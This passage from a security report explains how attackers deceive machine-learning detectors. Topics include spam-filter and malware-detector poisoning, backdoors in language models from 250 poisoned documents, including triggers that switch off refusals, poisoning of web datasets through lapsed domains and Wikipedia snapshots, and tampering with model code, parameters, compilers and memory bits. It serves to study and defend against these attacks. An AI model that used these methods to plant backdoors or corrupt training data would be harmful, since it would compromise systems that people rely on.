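share of spam containing the word ÷ (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it).

Suppose a word appears in 2 of 5,000 spam messages and 20 of 5,000 legitimate ones. Its spam score is 0.09, which suggests legitimate mail. After the filter trains on 101 attack messages that all contain the word, the count rises to 103 of 5,101 spam messages and the score rises to 0.83. If this happens to thousands of words at once, ordinary mail starts to look like spam to the filter.

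Nelson and colleagues tested this on real emails, mostly from the energy company Enron. With 101 attack messages among about 10,000, or 1%, the spam filter became so inaccurate that most users would gain nothing by keeping it. A list of 90,000 words from online discussion groups worked better in the attack than an English dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings.

The 1% figure understates the amount of poison, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledge. When attack mail made up 2% of the messages, it contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, so at 1%, roughly three words in four came from the attacker. Anyone who checked message lengths would have noticed the attack messages.

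A second attack aims to block a specific message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guesses words that the bid will contain and sends spam full of them. In a test with 20 target messages and 300 attack messages added to an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in each target changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. This attack is harder to detect because it has little effect on other messages.

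### Backdoors in malware detectors

Severi and colleagues studied a harder case, in which attackers cannot control the labels because these come from several antivirus engines. They therefore used clean-label poison. The attacker adds a trigger to harmless programs and submits them to a threat feed. The engines correctly label the programs harmless, and a detector trained on them learns to associate the trigger with safety. The attacker then adds the same trigger to malware so that the detector will classify it as harmless.

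The trigger was a combination of feature values. The researchers chose it using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to a model's classification. One strategy was to pick features and values for which the model had little evidence, so that a few new examples could easily change its classification. The other was to pick combinations already common in harmless programs. Those poisoned examples had to outweigh more genuine ones, but they were harder to find because they resembled them.

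The main test used EMBER, a public dataset with 600,000 labelled Windows programs for training. The trigger changed 8 of the 2,351 features. Before the attack, a detector built from decision trees caught all of the triggered malware. With 6,000 poisoned programs, 1% of the training set, it caught less than 3% on average. Poisoning 0.25% of the training set was enough to push detection below 50%. Accuracy on ordinary files fell by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. A neural network was more resistant and required larger triggers. It caught about 5% of the triggered malware when the trigger changed 32 features and 1% of the training set was poisoned.

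These figures assume that the attacker can set any feature freely, which is impossible with real programs. The researchers' tool could reliably change only 17 features. Under that limit, an attacker who could only query the model reduced detection to about 45% by poisoning 1% of the training data. An attacker who also had only a different model and a fifth of the training data, and used the less conspicuous strategy, reduced detection by about 11 percentage points at 1% poisoning and 40 at 4%. The trigger also damaged some of the malware, and in a sample of programs run in a sandbox, 61–66% of the successfully altered malware kept its malicious behaviour. Severi and colleagues add that all their attacks require knowledge of the features the detector uses.

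Later work suggests that results vary just as widely with detectors that read raw bytes. *RAMP* (2026) compares a plain trigger with a method that also uses adversarial perturbations, the kind of small crafted change used in evasion attacks. It tests two related neural networks, MalConv and MalConvGCG. The table gives the average success rate over five training runs:

| Poison share | MalConv, plain trigger | MalConv, RAMP | MalConvGCG, plain trigger | MalConvGCG, RAMP |
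|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 73% | 10% | 14% |
| 2% | 8% | 66% | 8% | 12% |
| 5% | 20% | 77% | 10% | 23% |
| 10% | 31% | 73% | 27% | 46% |

The choice of poison mattered far more than the amount against MalConv, while even attacks with 10% poison failed more than half the time against MalConvGCG. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points at 1% poison against MalConv. An attacker with only one chance could therefore do much worse than the average.

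*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) cites benchmark tests in which many poisoning methods worked less well than claimed when the network design, training procedure or data preparation differed from the original experiment. An attacker who submits files to a threat feed rarely knows any of these details, so the attack may work less well than published experiments suggest.

### False labels from antivirus engines

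Newer studies show that an attacker can indirectly influence the labels that several antivirus engines produce, by submitting files that the engines misclassify. Severi and colleagues had earlier thought it impossible for an attacker to control these labels.

*Trust Under Siege* (2025) describes a data poisoning attack on Android malware detectors. The attacker adds a small malicious pattern to a harmless app so that antivirus engines label it malicious. A detector trained on the app then learns that software like it is dangerous. By altering 0.015% of the training data, the attacker could make the detector flag a particular harmless app that nobody had tampered with, which could ruin its developer's reputation. To do this, the attacker has to know of a part of the app that the engines scan but the detector ignores, and add the pattern there.

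Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, removed this requirement for Windows programs. Antivirus engines still rely heavily on signatures, short byte patterns found in known malware. Learned detectors generally use features of much larger parts of the file. A small change to a file can therefore reverse an engine's verdict while barely changing the features the detector uses. If the file then enters the training set with that verdict as its label, the detector learns the wrong label for a program nearly identical to the attacker's target. The attack can make malware pass as harmless or a harmless program look malicious.

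The researchers chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs as targets, produced the labels with 13 antivirus engines, and trained eight detectors on the results. On average, the detectors misjudged the unaltered targets 92.08% of the time. The poison for each target was 0.06% of the training data, or 600 files in a training set of a million. The detectors' F1 score, a combined measure of missed threats and false alarms, fell by at most 0.15 percentage points on average, so ordinary testing would barely have revealed the attack.

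The 13 engines stood in for VirusTotal, the service many developers use for labels. When the researchers submitted altered files to VirusTotal itself, harmless programs received enough malicious verdicts to pass the thresholds that developers commonly use. Altered malware received substantially fewer malicious verdicts, but the researchers claim only a potential risk that it would evade detection. They did not poison a commercial detector, whose developer might combine VirusTotal's labels with its own analysis.

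In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to detect intrusions from summaries of network connections, including their duration and the gaps between packets. They report working backdoors with 0.001% of the training data poisoned, the smallest share in this group, and no loss of performance on clean data. In a dataset of ten million connections, that share is still 100 examples. Timing features made the most effective triggers, while features that count packets per second needed much more poison. The experiment used one benchmark dataset, and a real attacker would also have to generate network traffic with the right timing and get it into the training data.

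### The 250-document study

Most of these studies report poison as a percentage of the training data. This made the threat to large language models seem remote, because even a small percentage of their training data is a huge amount of text. Earlier researchers had planted backdoors by poisoning 0.1% of the text used for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage.

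The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio commonly estimated to make the best use of a given amount of computing power. They also trained some smaller models on half or double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into the training text and trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

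The researchers chose a harmless backdoor. Each poisoned document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it directly after pretraining, using perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

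The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough to raise perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size tested. It worked even on the largest model, which had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

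The table compares this with the older assumption, using the study's average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document:

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Documents needed to make up 0.1% | Documents that sufficed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | About 7,100 | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | About 24,000 | 250 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | About 83,000 | 250 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | About 155,000 | 250 |

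Larger models are harder to poison if an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, but they may be easier to poison if the attacker needs a fixed number of documents. Their developers collect text from more places, which gives the attacker more chances to insert poisoned documents.

The invented example with the four files suggests that the number might stay constant because clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to counter what the model learns from the poison. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples. If this explanation is right, the finding should not apply to every kind of poisoning. When an attacker wants to make a model worse at everything, or to change its answer on a subject that thousands of genuine documents cover, the clean data does counter the poison, so the percentage should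 matter again.

#### More damaging behaviour

The researchers tried two other backdoors. In one, they taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, whether these made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

The researchers planted the other, more dangerous backdoor during fine-tuning, the later and much shorter training that turns a language model into an assistant. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They found the same pattern with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning data would be harder for an attacker to reach, however, because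 it often comes from contractors rather than the open web.

No experiment in the study followed a backdoor from web text to a finished assistant. After pretraining, developers train a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, which might remove the backdoor. Souly and colleagues call earlier evidence on whether it does inconclusive. They also leave open whether more complex backdoors, such as one that makes an AI agent act maliciously in certain situations, require more poisoned documents. An attacker might want a language model that reviews security alerts to dismiss any alert containing a certain phrase. This is more complex than producing gibberish, so the study does not establish that 250 documents would be enough. The largest model tested was also small compared with leading commercial ones.

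### Access through web datasets

An attacker still has to get the poisoned documents into the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) noted that hundreds of papers had assumed this was possible, and they examined two ways to do it.

Some image datasets are too large to distribute, or would raise copyright or privacy problems, so their maintainers publish only a list of web addresses with captions or labels. Each developer then downloads the images, which may have changed since the maintainer listed them. If a website's domain name has lapsed, anyone can buy it and poison the dataset by supplying different images from the same addresses. For $60 a year or less, Carlini and colleagues could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. They bought some of the lapsed names and logged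 requests without supplying any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

To test whether so few images could do harm, researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the data, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. They left the captions unchanged. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. In a second test, the attack made a filter for sexual content flag a chosen picture more than 90% of the time.

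Older datasets were more exposed because more of their web addresses had lapsed. Three of the datasets examined contained faces labelled with names, which are used to train face recognition. Between 3.7% and 6.5% of their images were at lapsed addresses. Someone who bought those addresses could have put one person's photograph under another's name, though Carlini and colleagues did not test this.

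The second route is Wikipedia, which many developers use to train language models. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but developers download periodic snapshots rather than the live site. A false edit made just before a snapshot stays in that snapshot even if an editor removes it minutes later. Because Wikipedia made its snapshots on a predictable schedule, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the English articles. For 35 other languages, the median was 8.2%. They made no edits and concede that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures. But an attacker who needs a few hundred documents would have to poison only a tiny fraction of those articles.

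Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that anyone had already used expired sites to poison two of the datasets. They found one site that supplied different images under a new owner, but the owner was only showing advertisements. After they reported the problem, the maintainers of six datasets began publishing digital fingerprints of the images, which let developers detect replaced images. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no fingerprints.

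### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case of poisoning on the open web is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. According to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Researchers suspect that the articles are meant for machines because the network has few human readers. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of its sites. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, called the practice "LLM grooming" and made its case in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

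There is good evidence that chatbots have cited or repeated the network's claims. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and found that they repeated its narratives about a third of the time. But a chatbot that searches the web can repeat a Pravda article without having trained on it, in which case the article is false information, not data poisoning. NewsGuard wrote, in a passage reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that the network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data". The Alliance for Securing Democracy says that the material also enters the training data of major chatbots, but NewsGuard's test could not establish this.

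Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found little evidence of grooming in a small study. The chatbots they tested referred to pro-Kremlin sites only occasionally, mostly on questions that had received little coverage elsewhere. Riddle, an online publication about Russia, points out that these researchers described their method in detail. They put each question to each model four times, in both Manchester and Bern, while NewsGuard has not fully disclosed its approach. Both results can be true, because obscure false stories are likely to fall into data voids.

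The most direct evidence about training comes from an audit of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that the archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. These pages are therefore available for training, but developers filter the archive first, and a single monthly release contains about 2 billion items.

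DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, also tested what a model had learned. It gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of an archived article and checked whether the model could continue it word for word. The model reproduced almost all of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times in 2023. It could not reproduce articles from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages, so being archived was not enough for a text to be memorised.

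The same test could not settle the question for Pravda, because Llama's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. Even a positive result would have been hard to interpret. Pravda copies other outlets, so a model could have learned the same text from RT. A model that can complete a propaganda article from its first sentence may also still answer correctly when asked whether its claims are true.

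DFRLab nevertheless says that training data "has already been compromised" and that Pravda's articles will almost certainly skew future models' answers. It cites a finding that 250 documents can be enough to poison a model. But those documents taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger that hardly ever occurs in clean text, whereas a false story about Ukraine competes with a great deal of genuine reporting. The prediction is more plausible for obscure subjects and for languages with little text online. A better test would compare models trained with and without the Pravda pages, with web search switched off, on questions about the network's false claims.

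## How does algorithmic poisoning change the model itself?

Algorithmic poisoning can succeed even when every training example is clean, because the attacker tampers with the model or the systems that train and run it. The term is informal. The nearest standard term is "model poisoning", which NIST (2025) defines as an attempt to directly modify a trained model to give it malicious functions.

Other writers define these attacks differently. *Artificial Intelligence for Digital Security and Protections* (Sample and Eggers, 2020), a report on nuclear security, uses "algorithmic backdoors" for software that behaves normally until a critical event occurs. Its example is a program that hangs briefly when operators need to shut something down fast, which need not involve a learned model. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, counts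 tampering with the training program or the model as model poisoning but puts memory faults in a separate category. Here, algorithmic poisoning covers any of these changes that make a detector give wrong answers.

Algorithmic poisoning changes the training error *L* itself, the parameters θ, the function *f* or the threshold τ, while data poisoning changes the examples that go into *L*.

Suppose a malware scanner scores each file with a weighted sum of its features, and one feature, a rare string of bytes, has a weight of 0. An attacker changes that weight to −20. Every file without the string gets the same score as before, so a test on a million such files shows no loss of accuracy. Malware that contains the string now scores too low to raise an alarm.

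Retraining on clean data removes the change only if the altered component plays no part in the retraining:

| What the attacker alters | Access needed | Does retraining remove the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | The code, or a library it uses | No, if the developer reuses the code |
| Updates in federated learning | At least one participant | Usually, once the attacker stops taking part |
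| Parameters of a published model | The model file, or a place to publish a copy | Yes if training starts from scratch, but not always if it only adjusts the model |
| Structure of the model | The design code | No, if the developer keeps the design |
| Compiled form | The compiler | No, if the developer uses the same compiler |
| Bits in memory | The computer that runs the model | Reloading the model is enough, but the attacker can repeat the attack |

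### Training code that plants a backdoor

Developers rarely write all their own training code. They copy some of it from public repositories and use libraries that other people maintain, which gives an attacker places to alter the code.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, altered only the code that computes the training error. Ordinary code computes *L*(*f*(*x*; θ), *y*) for each example. Theirs also made a copy of the example with a trigger added, *x*⁺, and combined two errors:

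(1 − *a*) *L*(*f*(*x*; θ), *y*) + *a* *L*(*f*(*x*⁺; θ), *y*ₐ),

where *y*ₐ is the label the attacker wants and *a*, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of the backdoor. If *a* is too large, the model gets noticeably worse at its real task. If it is too small, the backdoor is unreliable. The code therefore adjusted the balance automatically during training.

The attack is called blind because the attacker never sees the training data, the running code or the finished model. A developer who inspects the stored dataset finds nothing wrong, since the altered copies exist only in memory. This is why the attack counts as algorithmic poisoning, even though the model learns from poisoned examples.

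The researchers planted backdoors in models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A single pixel or a physical object could trigger these backdoors. They also built a model that counted the faces in a picture but identified the people when the trigger was present. Another model judged whether film reviews were favourable, and rated any review that mentioned a chosen name as positive, so the attacker didn't have to add anything to the input. The models kept high accuracy on ordinary inputs. Processing the extra copies makes training take longer, which a developer who compared training times might notice.

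An attacker can also interfere with the randomness in training. Many developers use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of a network at each training step so that the network doesn't rely on any one of them. NIST describes an attack in which the attacker chooses these parts deliberately, making the model worse at recognising particular classes. This is hard to prove because training runs without tampering also produce different models.

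### Malicious updates in federated learning

In federated learning, several participants train one model without sharing their data. Five banks might build a fraud detector this way, for example. A server sends each participant the current model, each trains it on local data and returns an update, and the server adds the average update to the model:

θ_new = θ + (*u*₁ + … + *u*ₙ) / *n*.

Suppose ten participants train a model with only one parameter. Nine participants send an update of 0.1 and an attacker sends 10. The mean is (9 × 0.1 + 10) / 10 = 1.09, almost 11 times what it would have been if everyone had sent 0.1, while the median is still 0.1.

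An attacker who can estimate the other updates can make the mean of all *n* updates equal a target *t* by sending *nt* minus the sum of the others. If there are ten updates and the other nine sum to 0.9, the attacker reaches a target of 1 by sending 10 − 0.9 = 9.1. This becomes easier late in training, because the honest updates are small and partly cancel out. The attacker can then train a backdoored copy of the model, multiply its difference from the current model by about *n*, and send the result as an update, which replaces the shared model with the backdoored copy.

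Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues tested this method in *How to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2020), on an image classifier and a program that predicts the next word. When the server selected the attacker for a single round, the shared model immediately began making the planted error every time (100% accuracy on the attacker's task). The method worked much better than poisoning the attacker's local data and training on it as normal.

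According to NIST, however, most such backdoors fade unless the compromised participants take part regularly, because honest updates keep changing the same parameters. Backdoors last longer if the attacker puts them in the parameters the model uses least. NIST also reports that attacks meant to ruin the model's general accuracy usually require control of a large share of the participants. In the calculation above, one participant in ten moved the result a long way because the server used a plain mean, which is the weakest possible rule. A server can use a more robust rule, such as the median.

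Federated learning makes malicious updates hard to inspect because the server never receives the participants' data, and some systems encrypt the updates so that the server can read only their total. But the attack is possible only where outsiders contribute to training, so an attacker cannot use it against a malware scanner whose developer trains the model in-house.

### Published models with edited parameters

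Many developers start from a model that someone else has trained, which saves them most of the cost. An attacker can download such a model, alter its parameters and publish the result, or replace the genuine file on its way to a customer. Sample and Eggers list this replacement as a supply chain attack.

With TrojNN, an early method, the attacker doesn't need the original training data. The attacker picks a neuron, one of the network's small computing units, and calculates a trigger pattern that activates it strongly. Then, as NIST explains, the attacker retrains the model on other data containing the trigger. Because the trigger is built around a feature the network already responds to, the retraining needs to change less and disturbs the model's other behaviour less than it would with an arbitrary trigger.

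In 2023 the French company Mithril Security made a more precise edit to GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, so that it would identify Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. Mithril uploaded the model to Hugging Face under a name one letter different from EleutherAI, the original developer. The edited model scored almost the same as the original on a standard benchmark. Mithril had an interest in the problem because it was promoting a product for proving where a model comes from, but the demonstration did not depend on anything secret. The edit planted one false fact rather than a backdoor, and anyone who asked about the Moon landing could have discovered it.

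Customers usually fine-tune a downloaded model on their own data, but this may not remove a backdoor. NIST mentions backdoors designed to survive when the customer retrains only the last few layers of the network. Training from scratch would remove the altered parameters, but customers download a trained model to avoid that expense.

Reese, Izmailov and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that an altered model could fail unexpectedly or let an attacker take control of it at will.

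Algorithmic poisoning can have aims other than misclassification. Kiribuchi and colleagues cite experiments in which altered training programs made models leak their training data, and others in which altered models wasted computing power or gave misleading explanations of their decisions. A misleading explanation could help protect a backdoor by giving an analyst a harmless reason why a file had passed.

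### Changes to the model's structure or compiled form

A network's structure is its layers of calculations and the way their outputs feed into one another. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) added a path to this structure that responds to a trigger and influences the final output. This backdoor survived retraining from scratch because it is part of the design. NIST notes that the attacker needs access to the design or the training environment, for example because the owner has outsourced training to a cloud company.

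Design code is shorter than a list of parameters, and people can read it, so a reviewer might find the extra path. But in a study by Langford and colleagues, machine-learning developers recognised suspicious components as backdoors in only 37% of cases.

An attacker can also insert a backdoor after training, when a compiler translates the model into instructions for a particular chip, as Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues did in *ImpNet*. Inspecting the training data, training code and original parameters would not reveal the backdoor, nor would testing the model before compilation, because the backdoor does not exist until the compiler runs. Testing the compiled version would reveal it only if a test input happened to contain the trigger.

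### Memory faults that flip stored bits

A computer stores each parameter as a row of bits, and changing one bit can make the number vastly different. In the 16-bit format that many models use, 0.75 has an exponent field of 01110. If the first of those five bits flips to 1, the number becomes 49,152. A single value that large can outweigh everything else the network calculates.

An attacker can cause such a flip without permission to write to the model's memory. Memory chips store bits as tiny electric charges in closely packed rows. Reading some rows very rapidly can disturb the charge in neighbouring ones, an effect called Rowhammer. The attacker typically needs to run a program on the same machine as the model, which is possible when customers of a cloud service share hardware.

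In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) of the University of Toronto demonstrated the effect on a graphics processor. Earlier research had mostly studied it in computers' main memory. On an NVIDIA A6000, a card used for AI work, one flipped bit cut an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% in the worst case. This is sabotage rather than a backdoor, and a detector's owner would soon notice such a large drop. Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits but somewhat reduces speed and capacity.

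Another 2025 attack, OneFlip, planted a backdoor by flipping one bit in a computer's main memory. The flip increased a single weight in the last layer of a network, and the researchers calculated a trigger that strongly activated the input to that weight. The backdoor worked more than 99% of the time on average and barely affected ordinary accuracy. The attacker must know the model's parameters and flip exactly the right bit, but only some memory cells are weak enough to flip.

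An intruder who can write to memory doesn't need to rely on faults. In *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Costales, Mao and colleagues (2020) changed the parameters of a running model so that it made errors on chosen inputs. They kept the changes few and small to limit network traffic and avoid a malfunction that might reveal the attack. Both kinds of attack leave the model file on the disk intact, so checking that file would not reveal the change, though restarting the program would undo it.

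### Idaho's scenarios for nuclear plants

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory have examined what such attacks could do to nuclear plants that use machine learning to run with few or no staff on site. They proposed six scenarios in 2021, in a document that Sandia National Laboratories hosts. The next year, Spirito, Gomez and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous System Subversion Tactics*, reported on attempts to put the ideas into practice. Student teams at Georgia Tech and Idaho State University each succeeded in attacking a model, but they did not build most of the scenarios as proposed:

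| Scenario proposed in 2021 | Related work reported in 2022 | Form under this report's definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning a model built into a chip | No chapter on attacking such a chip | Mostly false information |
| Planting a trojan in an event classifier | Experiments on standard pictures and simulated reactor data | Algorithmic or data poisoning |
| Planting a lasting backdoor during training | Written scenario, with no separate experiment | Data poisoning |
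| Fooling face recognition at a door | Evasion experiments on pictures and reactor data | Camouflage |
| An insider copying a model | Experiments that copied test models | Outside the five forms (theft) |
| Manipulating a camera that guards nuclear material | No camera experiment | Camouflage |

The chip in the first scenario is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. Sensor readings from the plant arrive over a network, wait in a queue and pass to the FPGA, which classifies them quickly. The 2021 document describes three options for an attacker. The attacker could falsify readings at the sensors, but validation checks might reject them. The attacker could also take over the program that receives the readings, which would give access to all of them in one place, but the volume of data might overwhelm the attempt. Both options feed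 the model false information and leave the model itself unchanged. The third option, reconfiguring the chip, is algorithmic poisoning, which the document describes as probably the most expensive of the three.

The trojan scenario stretches an analogy from the TrojNN paper, which compares finding a trigger for a neuron to scanning someone's brain to learn what excites them. The 2021 document proposes choosing triggers by interviewing the plant's unsuspecting nuclear engineers about which events excite them. However, the neurons in TrojNN are in the network, so knowing what excites an engineer provides little information about them.

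Undergraduates did most of the 2022 research. Spirito and colleagues concede that many events in their written scenarios are unlikely to succeed, and offer the scenarios as starting points. But the experiments show that newcomers to the field could make the basic techniques work on test models.

#### A measured attack on a simulated reactor

In *Autonomous System Inference, Trojan, and Adversarial Reprogramming Attack and Defense*, Spirito and Lamb (2023) connected industrial control equipment to a simulated pressurised-water reactor. They built two versions of a control system, one with hand-tuned models and one with models tuned automatically by software. In each version, they attacked three models through the training data, the live data and the models themselves, for a total of 18 attacks. Neither version proved more secure overall.

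In the attack on training data, an imagined insider working during a plant shutdown replaced the recorded water flow into a steam generator with its maximum value. After retraining, the models that forecast flow made much larger errors. While reactor power was changing, the average error rose from 0.1992 to 5.0167 for the hand-tuned model and from 0.0138 to 7.1770 for the automatically tuned one. The hand-tuned model predicted too little flow, which could lead the control system to add too much water, while the automatically tuned model predicted too much, which could lead it to add too little. The models meant to detect malfunctions barely changed, so they would not have given a warning.

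Spirito and Lamb expect the plant's safety systems, such as relief valves, to compensate. They think the most plausible outcome is a shutdown and an investigation. Serious damage would require further attacks on the safety systems.

They call the altered flow values a trojan, but the values contain no trigger. The attack is data poisoning because it changed stored examples. An ordinary accuracy test on clean data would also reveal it, but would not reveal a good backdoor. Their chapter on trojans mainly discusses what such an attack might do and leaves the rest to future research. One passage refers to "the dataset you shared earlier", which reads like a chatbot's reply, so the measurements are more reliable than that discussion.

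### Why not do simpler damage?

An attacker who can rewrite a detector's code or parameters could usually do something simpler, such as deleting the detector, stopping its logs, or installing ransomware. Even if the attacker chooses to alter the detector, raising the threshold τ is easier than planting a backdoor. In the Idaho face recognition scenario, for example, the attacker could change the confidence setting that decides whether a face matches. Sample and Eggers concluded in 2020 that none of the attacks on machine learning they listed posed a higher risk than standard cyberattacks.

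Some attackers have chosen the simpler option. In December 2024, someone compromised the release process of Ultralytics, a company that distributes widely used software for the object detector YOLO. The attacker could have tampered with how customers' detectors were trained or run, but instead inserted a program that mined cryptocurrency.

Simple damage is usually easy to notice, though. When the Idaho project's researchers flooded their reactor testbed with network traffic, the simulator crashed and the controller displayed "Data Storm Detected". Raising τ makes a detector miss many threats, so a routine test would reveal it. A backdoor is harder to notice because the detector still catches everything except threats that carry the trigger. If the trigger occurs naturally in one file in a billion, a test on a million files has about a 0.1% chance of including it.

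An altered model can also reach many victims through one supplier. If a company sends the same detector to 5,000 customers, an attacker who alters it before release doesn't have to break into each customer's network, and customers will probably find nothing wrong when they test its accuracy. The 2021 Idaho document describes a similar attack on nuclear plants, in which the attacker poisons a model that a vendor sends out as a periodic update. It rates the skill required as medium, but assumes the attacker already has detailed access to the models or the vendor. Getting that access may be the hardest part.

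The attacker still has to carry out the theft or sabotage, and get the trigger into the input while doing it. This extra work makes little sense for a criminal who wants a quick payment, but it suits a government that wants to get past a particular detector years later. NIST's examples of real poisoning attacks all involve attackers who supplied bad data, not ones who altered a model. This is only weak evidence that algorithmic poisoning is rare, because a successful backdoor would pass the tests that owners normally run.

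## How do the five forms differ, and which are seen in practice?

### One scanner, deceived in five ways

An invented file scanner, simple enough to work out by hand, shows what each form changes. It calculates

score = suspicious calls + 3 if the file is packed − units of benign text

and raises an alarm at 5 or above. Suspicious calls are requests for system functions that malware often uses. A packed file is compressed, so its real code appears only when it runs. A unit of benign text is a passage that often occurs in harmless programs. The threat makes 4 suspicious calls, is packed and has no benign text, so it scores 7 and sets off the alarm.

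The attacker camouflages the threat by adding 3 units of benign text, which lowers its score to 4. The attacker hides the threat by putting it in an encrypted archive that the scanner can't open, so the file never gets a score.

An attacker who uses false information leaves the threat as it is and submits 1,000 harmless files that also score 7. The scanner raises 1,001 alarms. If the staff can review only 50, chosen at random, they have about a 5% chance (50/1,001) of finding the threat.

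In this example, data poisoning changes the threshold. Suppose the developer takes 10,000 files labelled benign and sets the threshold at the lowest whole-number score that at most 1% of them reach. Of these files, 300 score 4 or more, 100 score 5 or more, 20 score 7 or more and 1 scores 8 or more. One percent is 100 files, so the threshold is 5.

The attacker then gets another 100 harmless files into the collection. Each is packed and makes 5 suspicious calls, so it scores 8. The limit is now 101 of 10,100 files. A threshold of 7 would exceed that limit, because 120 files score 7 or more. The threshold therefore rises to 8, which exactly 101 files reach, and the threat passes with its score of 7. Adding 81 files would have been enough, because 101 files would then have scored 7 or more, which is just over 1% of 10,081.

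Algorithmic poisoning changes the scanner itself. If the attacker replaces the 3 points for packed files with 0, the threat scores 4.

The log shows a score of 4 for both the camouflaged file and the file that the altered scanner examined. An investigator can tell them apart by recalculating the scores with the original formula, which gives 4 for the first and 7 for the second.

Both kinds of poisoning also make this scanner look better to its owner. A threshold of 8 cuts the false alarms among the original benign files from 100 to 1, and removing the points for packing can only lower scores. Operators with too many alarms to review might welcome this. The higher threshold also lets through other criminals' threats that score 5 to 7, whereas the benign text helps only the file that contains it.

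| Form | What the attacker alters | When | Access needed | Typical error | How long it lasts | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflage | The threat's appearance | During use | Control of the threat; queries or a proxy help | Score too low | Until the detector learns the disguise | Nobody, unless others reuse the disguise |
| Hiding | The path from threat to detector | During use | Control of the container, or of the sensor or log | No score | Until someone opens the container or restores the log | Nobody, or everyone who relies on a disabled log |
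| False information | Other observations or statements | During use | A way to submit files, send signals or publish text | False alarms, or a false all-clear | Until someone checks or removes it | Everyone who uses the same alarms or sources |
| Data poisoning | Training examples or labels | Before training or retraining | A source that the developer collects from | Threats pass, sometimes only with a trigger | Until retraining without the poison | Every user of the trained model |
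| Algorithmic poisoning | The model, its code or its hardware | During training, delivery or use | Permission to change one of these, or a way to disturb it | Threats pass, sometimes only with a trigger | Until the owner replaces the altered part | Every user of the altered copy |

Attackers sometimes want an error other than the typical one. The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* lists three aims: causing damage, hiding something, and making operators lose faith in a system. In an example of the third, a video alarm treats stray cats and blowing trees as threats until someone takes it offline. False information could cause these false alarms, as could data poisoning that lowers the threshold for raising an alarm.

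In the invented scanner, lowering the threshold takes far more poison than raising it. The attacker would need to add 20,000 benign files with very low scores. The limit would then be 300 of 30,000 files, the threshold would fall to 4, and false alarms among the original files would triple, assuming more than 300 of those files score 3 or more. Raising the threshold took only 81 files because few benign files have high scores.

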